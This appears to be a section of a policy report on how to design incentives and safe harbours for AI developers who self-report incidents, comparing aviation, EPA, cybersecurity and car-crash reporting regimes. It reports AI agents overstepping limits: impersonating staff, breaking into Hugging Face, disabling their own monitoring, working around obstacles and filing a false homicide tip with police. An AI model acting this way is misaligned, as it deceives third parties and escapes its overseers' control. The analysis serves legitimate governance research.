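The last row is discouraging because outsiders have little chance of tracing many AI incidents. At a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $96 million before Tern reported. Raising the chance of discovery may be easier than imposing a penalty that large. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in October in which agents run by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts on the same day. Neely thinks each was open because it knew the other would publish. He offers no direct evidence of their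 motives, but his explanation is consistent with the arithmetic, because an organisation gains nothing by staying silent if discovery is certain.

### How large should the discount be?

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to reward a report without encouraging the conduct. In its model, a person who has done something harmful can report it and pay a fixed penalty, r. If he stays silent, the authority examines him with probability p, and if it does, he pays a larger penalty, s. He reports when r ≤ ps. He does the harmful thing in the first place only if his benefit from it is at least the smaller of r and ps.

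If the authority sets r equal to ps, people report and the harmful act is no more attractive than before. The authority also saves money because it doesn't have to examine anyone who has reported. If an examination costs c, the authority saves pc on average for each person who reports.

Considering official fines alone, Tern should therefore pay $2 million if it reports the incident, and the $1.5 million fine was too low. Suppose Tern could have prevented the false appointments by spending $1.8 million on a better test environment. It would have spent the money to avoid an expected fine of $2 million. But if reporting lowers the fine to $1.5 million, Tern would save money by skipping the work, letting the incident happen and then reporting it.

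The basic model assumes that people know what they have done, judge the odds correctly and don't mind risk. It also assumes that examinations are accurate and that imposing fines and processing reports cost society nothing. Kaplow and Shavell relax several of these assumptions. If people dislike risk, self-reporting works better, because it replaces a gamble with a certain payment. Inaccurate examinations also increase its relative advantage. Administrative costs reduce that advantage, because the authority has to process reports from people it would never have caught.

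Two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers poorly. It has no private plaintiffs, so a single authority controls everything a reporter pays. It also assumes that reporters know about their own misconduct, but a developer often doesn't know what its AI systems have done. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false homicide tip. A penalty for knowing concealment might discourage a company from searching its records, since it can't knowingly conceal what it hasn't found.

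The model also implies that the discount should be larger when the authorities were unlikely to find out otherwise. By that logic, OpenAI deserved only a small discount for admitting its part in the Hugging Face break-in, because the FBI already knew about the attack, but a large one for disclosing that its agents could switch off their own monitoring, a finding that California now cites against it.

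### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after a misunderstanding about when it could descend, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier and told their airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

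Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call for more details. They then remove the identifying information, return a slip that proves the person filed a report, and add selected reports to a public database. The FAA can't use the report in an enforcement case. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

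- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it

NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached, so the protection mostly covers events in which nobody was hurt.

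People have sent NASA more than two million reports, which is good evidence that they trust the system. Nobody can say with much confidence how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is, since people choose what to report.

Reports can be kept confidential even when the law requires them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, cites the European Union's aviation rules, which provide for both mandatory and voluntary reports, with names removed. The rules also protect people who make honest mistakes, but not those who are grossly negligent.

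Keeping reports anonymous is much harder in AI than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. If someone filed an anonymous report about hundreds of agents attacking a platform for sharing models, every reader would know which company was involved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing narrative with standard categories, each broad enough to contain several reports. With so few developers, the categories might have to be so broad that readers would learn little from them. The aviation system also protects individuals, so its closest counterpart in AI would be a confidential channel for a developer's own engineers.

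### Polluters who turn themselves in

Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. A company normally has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and fix it within 60. It must also prevent a recurrence, cooperate with the agency, and report the violation before a regulator or plaintiff would have found it. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

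If a company meets all nine conditions, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If the company found the problem by luck rather than through a systematic audit but meets the other eight conditions, the EPA cuts that part by 75%. The EPA can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. A factory that saved $300,000 by delaying a new filter may have to pay $300,000 even if it owes nothing else. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be the money it saved by leaving its sandbox badly sealed.

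In a 2004 study, Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found itself. They reported that companies mostly disclosed minor violations, such as paperwork failures. This might mean that companies commit few serious violations, or that they don't disclose the serious ones. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action. The model predicts this, because an inspection makes companies take the risk of discovery more seriously.

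In 2011 Toffel and Short also found that facilities that disclosed went on to comply better and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. That counts against the fear that leniency makes people careless. But the facilities chose whether to disclose, so those that did may have already wanted to improve.

### Hacking victims who share what they know

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits what officials can do with information that companies volunteer about an attack, rather than reducing a penalty. The information might be the internet address the attack came from or the flaw it exploited. Federal, state and local governments may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities or bring an enforcement action over them. Nobody can sue the company for sharing the information in the way the Act allows, but a customer can still sue over the poor security that let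 the hackers in.

The protection is narrow because Congress was mainly thinking of companies that somebody else had attacked. Those companies had little to confess, and secrecy about their weaknesses mostly helped the attackers. A developer whose model broke into a hospital has much more to confess, and the public has a stronger interest in holding it responsible.

The evidence that the Act encourages sharing is mixed. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the legal protection had not changed. Much of the fall came from the loss of one large contributor, so it shows how much a voluntary system can depend on a few participants, not that companies in general lost interest. Companies' lawyers also can't put much faith in the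 protection because it can expire, as it did for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it for a short period.

Limits on how reports can be used are compatible with mandatory reporting. In a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, Congress ordered mandatory reporting within 72 hours, but barred regulators from basing enforcement on the reports alone and kept the reports themselves out of evidence in court. Rep. Moran's pending AI bill would similarly combine a reporting duty with limits on how reports can be used.

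### Crash reports and the Cruise case

Companies that run automated cars get no such protection. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required them to report crashes. Companies initially had one day to report a serious crash after learning of it, and NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025. NHTSA publishes most of the information with the company's name, and it can use a report to open an investigation or press for a recall.

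This produces a public record that a voluntary system could not guarantee, but the record is easy to misread. A company whose cars transmit data automatically learns of more crashes than one that waits for complaints, so the company with more data can look more dangerous. NHTSA warns against simple comparisons for this reason.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise tried to show officials a video of the dragging, but connection problems interfered, and nobody told the officials what they had missed. Its first written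 reports to NHTSA left the dragging out.

Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA over the incomplete information. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. All three penalties were for withholding information, not for hitting the woman. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and misrepresentation. The suspension hurt the company far more than the $2.1 million in fines. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

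Nobody excused the crash itself, since Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software and reached a settlement with the woman. But if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, it would have avoided the fines and probably kept more of its regulators' trust. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to penalise such omissions. Its model shows that self-reports can reduce harmful conduct even when some people lie, as long as the authority punishes the lies it detects.

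Most AI incidents have no equivalent yet, because companies have no duty to report them. The FTC could still pursue a developer that misrepresented a system's safety by hiding known dangers, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* notes.

### What researchers propose for AI

The fullest recent proposal is Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Only one of its seven recommendations is leniency. Kara would expand mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the 2026 cases happened. To encourage early and candid reports, he would also have governments "pilot" safe harbours, rules that protect a company from some or all penalties if it meets stated conditions.

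Two more of Kara's recommendations would make it riskier for developers to stay silent. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and victims would have more reliable ways to tell whose agent had entered their systems. If the Philadelphia police had been able to tell that an Anthropic agent sent the false tip, Anthropic could not have counted on staying unknown. The other two recommendations concern what happens after a report. Kara wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. GovAI points out that even the European Union's rules don't require such investigations. Kara also wants developers to plan how to fix their failures, with follow-up checks on the repairs and a way to share the lessons across the industry.

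Earlier papers make related suggestions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators for companies that disclose near-misses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper led by Noam Kolt and summarised by the think tank IAPS, favours liability safe harbours for developers that take part in reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting systems in other fields sometimes accept anonymised or confidential reports to encourage reporting.

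Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Wei and Heim (2026), who studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also treat thresholds for mandatory reporting and voluntary channels as parts of one design. Combining them makes sense because legislators can define a break-in precisely enough to require a report, but reports of strange behaviour that nobody has seen before will usually have to be voluntary.

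The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include the largest developers, warns in its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) against conflating information sharing with incident reporting. The distinction could help with leniency, because a developer could share the technical lesson with other companies under a limit on how it can be used, and file a separate report that regulators could use in the ordinary way. But a company might then put all the important facts in the protected document rather than in the report.

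A reporting duty also needs a clear definition. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report its RubyGems intrusion under the European rules and has not said whether it reported the Medicare one. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It recommends reading the duty more broadly and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

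### The false homicide tip under each design

The Philadelphia case is a hard test because silence carried so little risk that a company considering only the expected penalty would have said nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote on 18 July that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the site of the killing, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Nothing public suggests that the message identified Anthropic. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) confirms that the police didn't know about it until the company told them.

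Anthropic reported the case anyway. It was about to disclose other cases that affected federal agencies, and may have worried that an employee would reveal this one or thought that the police should know. The model doesn't include such motives, and a law shouldn't rely on them.

Anthropic itself disclosed the most damaging fact. According to its report, quoted by The Pulse of NH, the company had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A plaintiff could call that omission careless. The table shows how each design would treat the incident, assuming that the design covered AI developers and that any time limit ran from 28 September, when Anthropic found the tip.

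| Design | Who would learn of it, and when | What others could use against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Police on 7 October; the public on 9 October | Everything it told the police or published |
| Aviation reports | A neutral body by 8 October; others later, without the company's name | Not the report; only evidence from elsewhere, such as the police's copy of the tip |
| EPA audit policy | The enforcing agency by 19 October | The report, but with a reduced fine or none; private lawsuits would remain possible |
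| 2015 use limits | Federal agencies, if and when Anthropic chose to share | Evidence from other sources, but not the shared information in an enforcement case |
| Crash reports | A federal regulator by 3 October; the public later, with the company's name | The whole report, plus penalties for anything it left out |

Under aviation's rules, someone would first have to decide whether the tip was a crime, since crimes get no protection. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give the police false information, but Geo News notes that the offence applies to "a person", and no person at Anthropic is known to have intended the tip. The 10-day deadline would cause more trouble because it can run from the date when the reporter *should* have known. An investigator could therefore ask why Anthropic hadn't noticed the form in July, a question that the other three designs don't raise as directly.

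The aviation design would preserve the technical lesson but might not give the police the information they need. Anthropic described most of its October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and other developers could use that information without knowing whose model it was. The police, however, have to find a particular false tip in their own records, and they may want advice about the company that sent it. According to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026), they are working with the city's law department.

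Under the EPA's approach, Anthropic would probably qualify for the full reduction, because it found the tip through its own review, told the police well within 21 days and stopped the test, and the tip did no serious harm. But the reduction would be worth little, because there may be no fine to reduce. No reporting law covered the incident, and it isn't clear that submitting the tip broke any other law.

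A rule like NHTSA's crash reporting would have informed a regulator soonest, but only if its definition of a reportable event covered incidents without a crash. NHTSA can define reportable crashes by injuries, airbag deployments and towed vehicles. An AI regulator could, for example, require a report whenever an agent submits something to a live system outside the company without being instructed to. This would cover both the false tip and the visa applications, but it might also produce thousands of reports about trivial actions, such as filling in a newsletter form.

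The police should hear about such a tip even if the regulator offers confidentiality. A developer can tell the owner of an affected system what happened and when without giving a full analysis of its own failures. A law could require this short notice immediately and protect parts of the longer analysis.

### Does a safe harbour let companies buy immunity?

A serious objection from critics of safe harbours is that a rich developer could run a reckless test, file a report when it goes wrong and carry on as before, so that reporting would in effect permit the recklessness. Tern's choice to skip the $1.8 million repair shows that this worry is justified when the discount is too large.

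Existing disclosure programmes limit the leniency they offer. The EPA recovers the profit from a violation and refuses leniency to repeat offenders, and the FAA excludes deliberate violations. Applied to AI, these rules would deny a safe harbour to a developer that knew its sandbox was leaking and kept testing. OpenAI would have had difficulty qualifying in the Hugging Face incident, because its staff had seen models reach the open internet weeks earlier. Neither agency stops victims from suing. A safe harbour that did would be much harder to defend, because the government would be giving up claims that belong to the victims.

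*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes something closer to that bargain. Developers could opt in to certification by government-authorised private bodies, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. They would have to meet the standards beforehand, so they couldn't gain protection by confessing after an incident. But a victim might lose a claim against the developer without having agreed to anything. The protection would not have applied to Hugging Face or the false tip, because no customer misused the model in either case.

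Use limits could also let a company put every damaging fact into its report and then argue that any later evidence came from it. A similar problem arose after Congress gave the White House aide Oliver North immunity for his 1987 testimony on the Iran–Contra affair. Prosecutors had gathered evidence of their own, but an appeals court set aside his convictions because witnesses might have drawn on what they had heard him say. A use limit for AI could avoid this by letting officials use any log or witness they can obtain independently, even if the report led them to it. Developers would then have less protection and less reason to report, but that is worth accepting so that officials can still pursue serious cases.

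Generous terms are better suited to near-misses. If a monitor stops an agent just before it leaves the sandbox, there is no victim to compensate, outsiders are unlikely to find out, and other developers could learn from the failure. Keeping the report fully confidential would sacrifice little. Once an agent has entered someone else's system, leniency is harder to justify and should depend on how quickly and completely the developer reports.

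Developers also need to know who is promising not to use their reports against them. The FTC could agree not to use reports that go to the Super Intelligence Force, but this would not have stopped California from suing OpenAI or a hospital from suing Tern. Only Congress could bind the states and private plaintiffs as well. A federal safe harbour that did so would displace state law, and its supporters would face the same fight over preemption that has stalled the other bills.
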